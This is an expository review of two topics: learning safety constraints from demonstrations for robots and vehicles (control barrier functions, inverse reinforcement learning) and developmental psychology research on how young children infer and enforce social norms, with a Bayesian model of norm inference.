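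The truck has to plan ahead using its own braking distance. At 15 meters it is outside the bicycle's tube but can no longer avoid a crash. A program that only checks whether the current state is forbidden would let the truck get that close, whereas a planner that computes where the truck can still stop would brake in time.

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the tree itself by learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. With the truck and the bicycle, this gives the bicycle's 10 meters, which is no better than learning from the more agile vehicle alone. The proposal should work better with vehicles that have different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that turns well, since each can enter states that the other must avoid.

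They also suggest describing the constraint in terms that don't depend on the vehicle. If the learner knows in advance that the rule concerns position alone, a truck that drives slowly to within a meter of the tree shows that the ground there is allowed, and the learner can't forbid it merely because fast trucks stay away. This requires someone to know what kind of rule it is, because a learner that considers only position couldn't detect a speed limit, for instance.

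### A use for the larger set

For controlling the same vehicle, the tube is often more useful than the forbidden set. Many robots have a safety filter, a program that passes on a controller's commands and changes them only when they would be unsafe. A filter that forbids only contact with the tree acts too late to prevent a collision. The filter needs a set of safe states that the truck can always remain in, and the largest such set is everything outside the tube.

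One way to build a filter is with a control barrier function B, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter picks the command closest to the one requested that satisfies

dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(B) is simply B, the value may fall by at most 10 per second when it is 10 and by at most 1 per second when it is 1. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the vehicle never crosses.

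Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, used learned constraints to train such functions. They gave their program the vehicle's dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. The program learns a constraint by comparing expert demonstrations with simulated trips, uses it to label new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural network on those labels to serve as B. They compared the resulting filters with ones trained on the true labels.

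| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car with a fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Learned labels worked nearly as well as true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft that had to avoid the ground. Part of that gap came from a shortcut Yang and Sibai took to speed up training. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor collided in 9.3 percent of trials and succeeded in 87.6 percent. Two older methods that also learn barrier functions from demonstrations collided in 66 and 75 percent of quadrotor trials.

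The robot that can stop instantly has no tube beyond the obstacle, so it is a good check for states that nobody had reason to visit. The learned constraint covered the obstacle. As Yang and Sibai expected, it also covered open ground farther away, because the demonstrations were concentrated near the middle.

The results depended heavily on the cutoff score above which a state counts as unsafe, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four tasks. Yang and Sibai recommend trying several cutoffs on validation data. If validation means counting collisions, someone must already know what a collision is, and the method was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

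### Whether a separate constraint is necessary

All of this assumes that the learner should produce a constraint. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is sufficient for many problems.

Programs usually enforce a constraint by training a policy to maximize r − λc, where r is the reward, c is a cost for violations and λ is a multiplier that training raises until the policy complies. When c is known, the program has to search for the right λ. In the inverse problem, c is unknown too. If c and 5c are both in the hypothesis space, a program that needs a multiplier of 5 can learn 5c directly and leave λ at 1. The search for λ is then redundant, and the problem reduces to inverse reinforcement learning of a correction to a known reward. This simplification requires every nonnegative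 multiple of a candidate cost to be a candidate too. A network whose scores must lie between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues trained, doesn't meet that requirement.

On five simulated robots, the best version of the simpler method earned significantly more reward before its first violation than an established constraint-learning method, and it generally broke the constraint in fewer episodes. But the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping λ. Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that inverse reinforcement learning can be competitive.

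Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that the simpler method trains more efficiently. Their upper limit on the number of samples it needs is lower than the other method's by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Since these are upper limits, the real difference may be smaller.

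They object that in a new environment, a larger gain can outweigh a correction to the reward, just as it can outweigh any fixed penalty. They tested this on four small grids. In the original environments, the reward for reaching the goal was 1 and the agent moved at random 5 percent of the time. In the new ones, the reward was between 2 and 15 and the agent moved at random 10 percent of the time. Agents that kept the learned correction entered forbidden cells, while those with a learned constraint stopped doing so as training went on. Yue and colleagues prove that a hard constraint carries over to a new environment, but only for actions that are forbidden in both environments and would earn more reward than the expert's in both.

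The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hugessen and colleagues would use the learned cost as a constraint in the new task and search for a new multiplier there, rather than keep the correction fixed. The grid experiment didn't test this. For it to work, the cost must be zero wherever behavior is allowed. They train the cost toward zero on the expert's states, but allowed states that the expert rarely visited could still keep a small positive cost. If the new task allows no cost at all, the multiplier will keep growing until the robot avoids those states too. Peng and Billard found a similar fault in the HalfCheetah comparison.

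## Telling a norm from a habit or a preference

The visitor to the foreign cafeteria couldn't tell at first whether the diner went to the tray rack because of a rule, a preference or a habit. A young child faces the same question about almost everything adults do.

### Four features of a norm

Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, list four features of a norm. The tray rule illustrates them:

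- A norm sets a standard of correctness. A diner who leaves a tray on the table has done something wrong, even if nobody notices.
- It has normative force, meaning that it gives people a reason to act. Diners are able to leave their trays behind, but they have a reason not to, and a reason to object when others do.
- It is general. It applies to every diner in the cafeteria, including those who don't mind a messy table.
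- It depends on context. The same diners can leave their plates on the table in a restaurant with waiters.

A preference isn't general, and a habit sets no standard, so someone who departs from a habit does something unusual rather than wrong.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they don't demand it of each other, so it is only a widespread preference. They do demand that others line up to order. Common behaviors are usually also the ones people demand, but there are exceptions. When customs change, people may go on demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do. Nearly everyone may also do something that hardly anyone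 insists on, because it benefits them anyway. An observer who only counts how many people comply can therefore miss a norm or mistake a common behavior for one.

Psychologists often call what most people do a descriptive norm and what most people approve of an injunctive norm. In this section, "norm" on its own means the injunctive kind. *Children adjust behavior to reflect local norms* credits the distinction to Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, who varied the amount of litter in a parking garage. People littered more when there was already a lot of litter. But they littered less when there was a single piece than when the garage was clean, apparently because the single piece drew their attention to the rule against littering.

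### Why copying is not enough

A child who carries a tray to the rack after watching adults do it may be following a rule or just copying them. Schmidt and Rakoczy give the example of a toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward. The move complies with the rules of chess, but the toddler may not know that chess has rules.

From around their first birthday, infants expect different people to use an object or a word in the same way, but they don't expect people to share tastes. So they seem to separate conventions from preferences quite early. But expecting everyone to do something is different from thinking that everyone should. Schmidt and Rakoczy compare a descriptive expectation to a weather forecast, which is simply wrong if it rains on a day that was supposed to be dry. If a diner ought to return a tray and doesn't, the diner is at fault. Experimenters can't distinguish these two kinds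 of expectation by measuring how long an infant looks at a surprising event.

Researchers can ask preschoolers whether an act is wrong and why, but very young children can't manage such interviews. An older child may also know that adults call an act "not okay" without seeing the rule as a reason to do anything.

Protest is better evidence of a norm. An onlooker who tells a diner to take the tray back is treating the failure to return it as the diner's mistake. The evidence is stronger when the act doesn't affect the onlooker, which is called third-party protest, because a child who shouts when somebody takes her toy may only want the toy back.

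### The daxing experiments

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, used third-party protest to study German children too young for interviews. Their first experiment included 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. One game, modeled on pool, used a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a building block, and a bat made by fitting together two pieces of wood.

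While a puppet called Max was away, an adult got the block into the gutter in two ways, by pushing it with the bat and by tipping the board. In the experimental version, she called the push "daxing" and treated the tipping as an accidental mistake. In the control version, she presented both as things one could do. The child had a turn, and then Max came back, said either that he was going to dax or that he was going to show the child something, and tipped the board twice.

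Max made the same move in both versions, but it was a mistake in only one. A child who just preferred to see the bat in use would have objected equally often in both. Every child did two experimental and two control tasks, with different objects.

Coders watched the recordings and noted what each child did before, during and after each of Max's moves. They counted a response as normative protest if it included normative language, such as "No! It does not go like this!", and as imperative protest if it was a command without such language, such as "Take the stick!" A command is weaker evidence of a norm, because the child may only be saying what she would like to see. But if she gives more commands in the experimental version than in the control, that still suggests she has noticed a mistake. The coders scored each task by the strongest response in it, so a child could protest in zero, one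 or two tasks of each version.

The three-year-olds used normative language significantly more often when Max's move was a mistake than when it wasn't. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) report that they averaged between 0.8 and 1 normative protest for every two mistakes. The two-year-olds' use of normative language didn't differ significantly between mistakes and correct moves. When the researchers also counted commands as protest, children protested more at mistakes, and this effect didn't differ significantly between the age groups.

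In a second experiment, Rakoczy and colleagues taught 24 three-year-olds the same game in both versions. The children first built with some blocks, then learned a game in which one block served as a die and players could put another block through a hole in a wall only when the die showed blue. Max then said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build than dax, and in both cases he built with the blocks. The children protested much more when he had said he would dax. The researchers simplified the games for another 24 two-year-olds, who used almost no normative language but again protested more at the mistakes.

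Based on the reported test statistics, the average difference between versions, counting both kinds of protest, was about 1.5 standard deviations for the three-year-olds in the second experiment and 0.5 for the two-year-olds.

The adult had marked tipping the board as a mistake in the first experiment and explained how to play in the second, so none of these children had to discover a rule from one-sided evidence. The experiments test whether children apply a known rule to someone else, not whether they can infer a norm from a single unexplained action. Rakoczy (2008), in *Taking Fiction Seriously*, came closer to testing an unstated rule by using pretend play. A child and an adult agreed, for example, that one object was a sandwich and another was soap, and children protested more when the puppet pretended to eat the soap.

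### What else protest could mean

A child who notices a mistake may be too shy to protest. In the first daxing experiment, children who had intervened more in the warm-up tasks also protested more later, with a correlation of 0.46, or 0.32 after controlling for age. The two-year-olds' lack of normative language is therefore poor evidence that they don't understand norms.

In the warm-up, the experimenters had Max make three practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool he needed, to show children that they could intervene. Brandl and colleagues point out that this may have taught the children that Max was incompetent, so "It doesn't go like this" could have been an offer of help. Because every child did the same warm-up before both versions, it can't by itself explain why they protested more in one. But Max needed help only when he had tried to dax and failed, so a wish to help would produce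 the same difference.

An experiment with Turkish two- and three-year-olds, which Brandl and colleagues describe, supports this concern. A puppet either seemed unwilling to make the correct move or was unable to, for example because its hands were tied together. The children offered more help when the puppet was unable to make the move, but they used just as much normative language. It seems odd to blame a puppet with tied hands for breaking a rule, so normative language may not always express blame.

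Max also contradicted himself when he said he would dax and then did something else. Brandl and colleagues tested whether this mismatch could have caused the protests. They used toy figures to act out a story for 37 children aged three to five. In the story, a father explained the traffic-light rule to his children. When one of the toy children crossed at a red light, only five of the 37 said anything, one of them in normative language. When a toy child said it would cross the road but crossed the yard, 15 objected, six of them in normative language.

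The story format doesn't seem to explain the low number. When Brandl and colleagues acted out the daxing game with small figures for another 32 children, 15 protested in normative language. But this story also contained the mismatch, so the result is what one would expect if the mismatch causes the protests. The traffic-light result also shows that children who know a rule may not protest when it is broken. About 97 percent of the answers to questions about the rule were correct, yet most of the children said nothing when they saw a figure break it.

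Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, removed the mismatch by using location instead of an announcement. Familiar objects had their usual use at one location and a special use in a game at another. The puppet used them in the usual way, which was a mistake only at the game location, and three-year-olds still distinguished the two cases.

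This leaves the possibility that children were defending the adult's authority. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing study, they noticed that many children first looked to the experimenter and stepped in only when she ignored them. A child who thinks "she told us to do it this way" may not see the rule as shared. Brandl and colleagues also reviewed eleven papers and judged that mismatch, authority or helping could explain the protests in all but two. In one of those two, a puppet tore up another puppet's drawing, and the other was about property. The protests in these papers are good evidence that children object to harm and to taking other people's things, but they don't show how children understand an arbitrary rule.

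Children may also protest to defend a routine rather than a norm. A child who says "That's wrong" may only be annoyed that something unexpected has happened. Brandl and colleagues would want evidence that she thinks people expect this behavior of one another. The second daxing experiment answers part of this objection. In both versions, Max departed from the game the children had just been playing, so children who only wanted the game to continue should have protested in both. But in the control version, the children also knew what to expect because of Max's announcement, so surprise could still explain some of the difference.

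Brinck (2014), in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, raises the more basic objection that the rules that define a game aren't social norms. Someone who tips the board hasn't daxed, just as someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, but neither has necessarily wronged anyone. This limits what the results show about norms such as waiting one's turn. The game can still serve as a test, since a player who joins in can play it incorrectly.

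Brandl and colleagues accept that an understanding of norms often seems to explain the protests best, but they also want other evidence. They imagine a girl whose bedtime is eight o'clock. When her mother comes to turn off the light early, the girl points at the clock, and she protests only after her mother ignores this. Her pointing suggests she thinks the rule limits what her mother may do, and obedience to her mother would not easily explain that.

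### Children in eight societies

Most of this research took place in Europe and North America. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022) studied 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Three were urban, in Argentina, Germany and India, and five were rural, in Namibia, Kenya, Bolivia and Argentina.

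The children learned to sort red and blue blocks, each round or square. A video taught half of them to sort by color and half by shape, with wording such as "This is how you play this game." Each observer in the main comparison first watched a child who had learned the same rule, and later one who had learned the other rule. Neither the observer nor the player knew that there were two rules, so a player correctly sorting by shape seemed to be making mistakes to an observer who had learned to sort by color.

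Observers intervened about 3.6 times as often when the rules conflicted (95 percent interval 2.3 to 5.4). This held in all eight societies, although the estimates for the two conditions overlapped in Leipzig. Hai||om children in Namibia intervened the most and children in Leipzig the least. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected the weakest effect among the Hai||om, who until recently lived as hunter-gatherers and who tolerate children who don't comply.

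When they protested, city children used commands and references to the rule about equally often, whereas children in all five rural groups mostly used commands. Coders who accepted only normative language, as in the strict coding of the daxing experiments, would conclude that the rural children had a weaker grasp of norms, even though those children intervened about as often as the city children or more often.

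Because the observers were watching other children, these results don't depend on how children see an incompetent puppet. But the design is weaker than the one with Max because the player sorted differently in the two conditions, and sorting that broke the observer's rule was also unexpected. The study shows that children in very different societies correct peers who depart from a rule they have learned, but it can't separate their sense of what is right from their surprise. The order of the conditions was also fixed, so observers may have become more comfortable intervening by the time the rules conflicted.

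Despite the interventions, only 20 of the 188 players switched to the observer's rule. The observers in those pairs had intervened 22 times on average, compared with 9 times in the other pairs.

### From what is common to what is right

Children may also treat a habit as a norm without hearing anyone object. Steven Roberts and colleagues told children about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who liked different things, such as different toys. They then described a Hibble who played with the Glerks' usual toys. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children between 4 and 13 thought it was bad for individuals not to behave like their group. The tendency weakened with age, and adults didn't share it. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* describes the same tendency in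 mainland China, with some differences from the American results.

Tworek and Cimpian argue that people move from "is" to "ought" partly because of how they explain regularities. People who wonder why everyone gives roses on Valentine's Day tend to think of a feature of roses, such as their beauty, rather than history or advertising. If people give roses because they are beautiful, giving them seems like a good thing to do. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this account.

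However, children don't always conclude that people should do what is common. Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026), in *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, told 234 American children aged six to nine that various behaviors were common or uncommon. On average, this changed the children's ratings of what people should do, except when the behavior was a matter of personal preference. But when the researchers asked for ratings before and after giving the information, the children didn't consistently change their answers. What is common may therefore matter more when a child has no opinion yet. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, concluded from six studies with 2,671 participants that adults use such information too.

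If everyone does something, it is often reasonable to guess that they should, because norms make behavior common. The guess is wrong for adding milk to coffee, which is common but not required, so a child who relies on such guesses needs some other way to learn which common behaviors are optional.

### Separating shared norms from individual goals

A machine can separate norms from desires by using Tan and Ong's proposal that norms are shared while desires belong to individuals. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built this assumption into simulated agents that gather apples beside a river. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's land and a duty for cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it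 is more than 30 percent polluted. A newcomer watches them and considers 68 candidate prohibitions and obligations.

After each action, the newcomer updates the probability of each norm by Bayes' rule:

P_new(norm) ∝ P(action | state, norm) × P_old(norm)

The newcomer works out Q, the long-run value of each available action to the other agent, including a penalty for breaking the norm. The probability that the agent takes an action is proportional to exp(Q).

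Suppose that taking a neighbor's apple has a value of 2 and walking past it has a value of 0. Without a norm, an agent would take the apple 88 percent of the time. If a norm lowers the value of taking it by 5, to −3, the agent walks past 95 percent of the time. Walking past is therefore about eight times as likely with the norm as without it. A newcomer who initially gives the norm a 5 percent probability will raise it to 30 percent after seeing one agent walk past, 77 percent after two and 96 percent after three.

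If an agent takes the apple, the odds that the norm exists fall by a factor of about 19. They would fall to zero in Scobee and Sastry's method, which treats violations as impossible, whereas this model only penalizes them.

The candidate norms can be combined in 2^68 ways, too many to compare, so the newcomer updates its belief in each norm separately, as if that norm were the only one. It learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions of steps. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples, to which the newcomer assigned an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

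The newcomer also accepted many norms that the others weren't following. The table shows the averages when all five norms were in force. A norm counted as accepted once its probability reached 95 percent.

| Steps observed | Real norms that it accepted | Accepted norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the newcomer had accepted roughly 13 norms, about nine of which weren't among the five. Some of these did little harm because they followed from real ones. If cleaners must act when the river is 30 percent polluted, they must also act when it is 40 percent polluted. Others were mistakes. The newcomer sometimes inferred a ban on moving while the river was more than 55 percent polluted, because regular cleaning meant it never saw anyone move in such conditions.

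More observation doesn't correct this kind of error, because the river stays clean. The model also doesn't distinguish norms from habits. It defines a norm as a rule that all agents comply with most of the time, which covers the first half of Malle and colleagues' definition but omits the demand that others comply. The agents never protest or punish, so their behavior can't reveal such a demand. The newcomer can distinguish a norm from the pursuit of apples, but if all agents habitually walked around trees clockwise and that rule were among its candidates, it would learn the habit as a norm.

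In a group of such agents, a mistaken belief that a norm exists can become true. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested three learners without any experienced agents. Each sometimes followed a norm it thought might exist, and the others took this as evidence for the norm. The group eventually agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. When agents died and newcomers replaced them, prohibitions could survive even with lifespans of 50 steps, but duties that applied only to certain roles were often lost even with lifespans of 600, partly because newcomers had few agents in the same role to watch.

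This model takes the agents' individual goals as known. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, instead try to learn differing goals and a shared constraint from the same unlabeled demonstrations. In their test, ten paths across a grid came from a walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The program is told that there are two types of walker, but not which paths belong to which. It repeats three steps:

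1. It estimates how likely each path is to have come from each type.
2. It adjusts each type's preferences to fit the paths that probably belong to it.
3. It adds forbidden cells one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does, using the paths of both types together.

On a five-by-five grid, the program's error was 0.027, equivalent to less than one wrong cell, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single known goal. Learning two sets of preferences doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lower error. When Shah and colleagues made the program explain all the paths with one set, its error averaged 0.027 over 50 runs, compared with 0.023 with two sets, and this difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. The older methods may have done worse because they couldn't learn preferences at all.

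The program correctly marked the water as forbidden, along with a few harmless cells that neither walker had visited. It also learned that both walkers disliked water, which Shah and colleagues count as correct. The test therefore can't show whether the program would distinguish a ban on water from a dislike that everyone shares. A test of that would need demonstrations from a walker who liked water but still went around it.

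## Inferring a norm from a single action

The newcomer in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation needed several observations to become confident of a norm, even though it knew what the other agents wanted. But after watching one adult do something once, for no obvious purpose, three-year-olds sometimes object when someone does it differently. In the daxing experiments, the adult named the game and marked the mistake or explained how to play. Researchers later removed this kind of help to see how little a child needs.

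### An adult who seems to know the toy

Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, tested 64 children aged 34 to 38 months in German daycare centers. Nobody told the children how anything should be done. Each child did four tasks with different objects, and each task had three phases:

1. While the puppet Max slept, an adult did something unfamiliar with the objects. In one task, he used a suction head to push a block across a Styrofoam board into a gutter.
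2. The child got the objects, with the words "Now, you can have that," and could do what she liked with them.
3. Max woke up and used the objects differently. In the board task, he lifted the board so that the block slid into the gutter. The adults looked away and pretended to write.

The researchers varied the adult's behavior in two ways and assigned 16 children to each of the four combinations. In half the sessions, the adult sat with the child, called her by name and made eye contact three times during the action. In the other half, he was a stranger working at a separate table. He never looked at anyone, and the child noticed him because he made a noise with his box and talked to himself.

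The adult also seemed either to recognize the objects or to improvise. When he recognized them, he took them out of his own box without hesitation and hummed as he went through the steps. When he improvised, he came across an unfamiliar box, said "Huh, what's that?", held a finger to his chin and shrugged after each step. He performed the same action in both cases, without difficulty.

Children protested even though no version of the study used normative language, and they didn't protest more when the adult addressed them. This suggests that they needed neither normative language nor teaching to infer a norm. The table shows how many children protested in at least one task.

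| | Adult seemed to recognize the objects | Adult seemed to improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the child | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Adult ignored the child | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

On average, children protested in 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to recognize the objects and in 1.13 when he seemed to improvise. Protests included commands, pointing at the tool Max hadn't used and telling on him to the adult, as well as normative language. Whether the adult had addressed the child made almost no difference. With 32 children on each side of that comparison, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 0.7 tasks, half the effect of the adult's manner.

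### Protest and the child's own copying

Children also copied the confident adult more, reproducing his whole action in 2.56 of the four tasks on average, compared with 1.75 for the improvising adult. They might therefore have protested only because Max did something different from what they had just done. To check this, Schmidt and colleagues compared the two versions separately for tasks in which the child had copied the whole action and those in which the child had copied part of it.

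| What the child had done | Protest rate, adult recognized the objects | Protest rate, adult improvised |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the whole action | 70% | 42% |
| Copied part of the action | 48% | 16% |

The adult's manner still mattered in both rows, so copying doesn't account for the whole difference. The comparison is no longer fully random, because his manner also influenced who copied him. But a child who copied a hesitant adult was probably keener on the action than most, which should have made her more likely to protest. Children didn't copy the adult at all in 20 tasks, and they protested in only one of those.

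Schmidt and colleagues also consider whether the children simply preferred the adult's way of using the toy. They reply that such a preference should have been equally strong in every version. This reply is less convincing, since a child may well like an action better when someone performs it with confidence. The comparison among children who copied the whole action supports the reply a little, because all of them had liked the action enough to try it.

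Children still protested in more than a quarter of the tasks after seeing the adult improvise, possibly because Max again made practical mistakes in the warm-up, which may have left them critical of anything he did. Schmidt and colleagues also suggested that young children may assume by default that what adults do follows a norm. They proposed testing this with acts that were clearly accidental or personal.

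### Junk from a trash bag

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, took up that suggestion with three-year-olds. As Schmidt and Rakoczy describe the procedure, the child happened to see an unknown adult take some junk out of a trash bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward a little with a piece of wood. The children copied the adult's action and protested when someone else later used the same junk in a different way.

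In the 2011 experiment, the confident adult acted as if the objects had a known use. A broken snail shell has no proper use, and the adult in the later experiment did not act as if it had one. Hardecker et al. (2023) note that children inferred a norm even when the adult was obviously improvising. Children failed to infer one only when the adult marked the action as an accident.

The two experiments are compatible. Improvising reduced protest in 2011 but didn't eliminate it, and more than half of the children who saw the adult improvise protested at least once. Familiarity with the objects therefore appears to strengthen the inference, but children need only a sign that the adult acted on purpose. The accident version also makes it less likely that the children just disliked seeing the junk used in a new way, since they could have disliked that after an accident too.

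Schmidt and colleagues (2016) call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists". The phrase echoes "promiscuous teleology", a name for young children's tendency to see a purpose in natural objects.

### Natural pedagogy

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy had offered a different explanation of how children learn so much from single examples. It holds that human infants are born ready to be taught, and that adults mark a lesson with ostensive signals, which show the infant that a message is meant for her. *Meaning as mentalization* (2024) lists three for which there is evidence at around four or five months: eye contact, taking turns with the infant, and the high, melodic speech that people use with babies.

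On this theory, an infant who notices these signals expects to learn something general. If an adult catches a baby's eye and then lifts a bell with a hook, the baby would learn what hooks are for. If the adult does the same thing without signaling to her, she would learn only what this person did with this hook. With the signal, one example would be enough, because the adult has in effect presented it as typical.

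The 2011 results count against this theory. Ostensive signals weren't necessary, since 14 of the 16 children who watched the confident stranger protested. Nor were they sufficient, since an improvising adult who used the child's name and looked her in the eye prompted hardly more protest than one who ignored her.

Schmidt and colleagues anticipate the reply that the stranger was teaching after all, since he sat near the child, handled toys and openly showed what he thought of them. They answer that these aren't the signals the theory had named. A defender of the theory could add that the confident adult raised his index finger three times and hummed with a rising tone, even at the separate table, which looks rather like a lesson. But using the child's name and making direct eye contact, which are much clearer signals, had no measurable effect.

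The theory can better explain the results with the improvising adult. *Meaning as mentalization* describes ostensive signals as a way to recognize that a knowledgeable partner intends to pass on knowledge. An adult who asks "Huh, what's that?" plainly doesn't know the toy, so a child has no reason to treat what he does next as a lesson. But this doesn't explain why addressing the child didn't increase protest when the adult did seem to know the toy. The children had room to protest more, as they let Max's action pass in more than a third of those tasks.

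Age may matter as well. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* (2015) treats natural pedagogy as the earliest form of learning from communication, which children later supplement with what they learn from sentences. By the age of three, children may have several other ways to recognize general knowledge. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a six-month-old depends on ostensive signals.

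The evidence from infants is also disputed. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) argues that it isn't sound, noting, for example, that infants pay attention to eye contact but don't consistently prefer a direct gaze to an averted one.

### What teaching adds

Teaching could still affect how firmly a child holds on to a norm. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues tested this by giving children repeated evidence against one (*Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, 2015). They showed 48 three-year-olds two actions, including the one with the block and the board. For some children, an adult called the child by name, said "Look!" and demonstrated the action. The others watched a stranger do it for herself at another table. In both versions, the adult named the action aloud ("Now I'm daxing"), a clue that the 2011 experiment had left out.

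After the child had a turn, a polar bear puppet did the task the other way. Four more puppets then did it the polar bear's way, one at a time. By the end, the child had seen one adult use the first method and five puppets use the second.

The two groups protested about equally at the polar bear. At the second puppet, the children who had been taught used normative language in an average of 0.42 of the two tasks, compared with 0.13 for the others. Other kinds of protest were about equally common in both groups, at 0.58 and 0.54. From the third puppet on, the groups did not differ significantly.

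Butler and colleagues conclude that children infer a norm with or without teaching, but give it up more slowly when someone has taught it to them. They predicted this from earlier work by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman on what objects can do. In that work, children expected new objects to work like the first one whether or not an adult had demonstrated it for them. When some of the new objects did not work, children who had seen a demonstration kept trying longer.

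However, the evidence from the puppets is weak. The averages correspond to normative protest in about 10 of 48 tasks in one group and 3 of 48 in the other, and the difference appeared with only one of the five puppets. A child might also protest less because she has noticed that the puppets ignore her, without having changed her mind about the norm.

Teaching may matter more for what a child concludes about actions that nobody has shown her. Butler and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Elizabeth Bonawitz and others in which preschoolers assumed that what an adult taught them about a new toy was all they needed to know. This assumption is reasonable if the teacher is knowledgeable and helpful, because such a teacher would probably have mentioned a second function. A stranger who uses a toy for her own purposes has no reason to show everything it can do. The absence of an action is therefore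 better evidence after a lesson, much as it is when a learner can assume strong sampling.

### Rules that children make up

In all these experiments, the child could suppose that the adult was following an existing practice. She can't suppose this when she invented the rule herself. In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) asked 128 five-year-olds to invent a way to play with a toy while some puppets were present. A new puppet then played with it the "wrong" way.

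Some children devised and played the game with others, some devised it alone but played it with others, and some did both alone. The five-year-olds protested at similar rates in all three versions. In a second study, 64 three-year-olds also protested, though less often than the five-year-olds. It didn't seem to matter whether the instructions asked for a game with rules or just for a way to play.

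Tomasello (2025), in *Children's developing understanding of social norms*, takes children's readiness to enforce their own game rules as a sign that they understand that norms rest partly on agreement, not only on adult authority. The children who devised a game and played it alone are hard to fit into this account, because nobody had agreed to anything. They may have thought that whoever invents a game decides how others should play it. They may also have treated the first use of a toy as its proper use, without thinking about where the rule came from.

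Some of the protest in the other experiments may also come from a general attachment to the first way of doing something, rather than from a belief about what adults do. But that attachment can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't easily account for the effect of the adult's confidence or for why children inferred no norm from an accidental action.

### What one act can show

Watching one person do something once may tell a child nothing about whether there is a norm. Suppose there are ten equally easy ways to get a block into a gutter. Either any way will do and each adult picks one at random, or exactly one way is right and all adults use it, but the child doesn't know beforehand which one it would be.

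A child sees an adult push a block with a suction head, one of ten possible methods. If any method will do, the probability of seeing this one is 1 in 10. If only one method is right, the probability is still 1 in 10, because the right one could have been any of the ten. The act therefore doesn't help her decide whether there is a single right method. She learns only which method is right if there is one. If a second adult then independently does the same thing, this favors a single right method by 10 to 1.

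A child who infers a norm from one act must therefore have other grounds for it. She may believe from the start that most deliberate acts follow a shared practice, or she may take the adult's manner as evidence. In Bayesian terms,

odds of a shared practice after the act = odds before × P(manner | shared practice)/P(manner | one-off act)

Suppose that adults look confident 90 percent of the time when they follow a shared practice and 30 percent of the time when they do something for the first and only time. Seeing an adult act confidently then triples the odds that the action follows a shared practice, and seeing hesitation divides those odds by 7.

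| Probability of a shared practice before the act | After a confident act | After a hesitant act |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 13% |
| 80% | 92% | 36% |

Whether a child infers a shared practice depends on the child's starting probability as well as the adult's manner. A child who starts by giving a shared practice a 5 percent chance still thinks it unlikely after watching a confident adult, while one who starts at 80 percent gives it a fair chance even after watching a hesitant adult. The children in the 2011 experiment behaved more like the second child, and the results with junk also suggest a high starting probability. Even with a high starting probability, an accident isn't evidence of what people should do, because it isn't an attempt to follow any practice.

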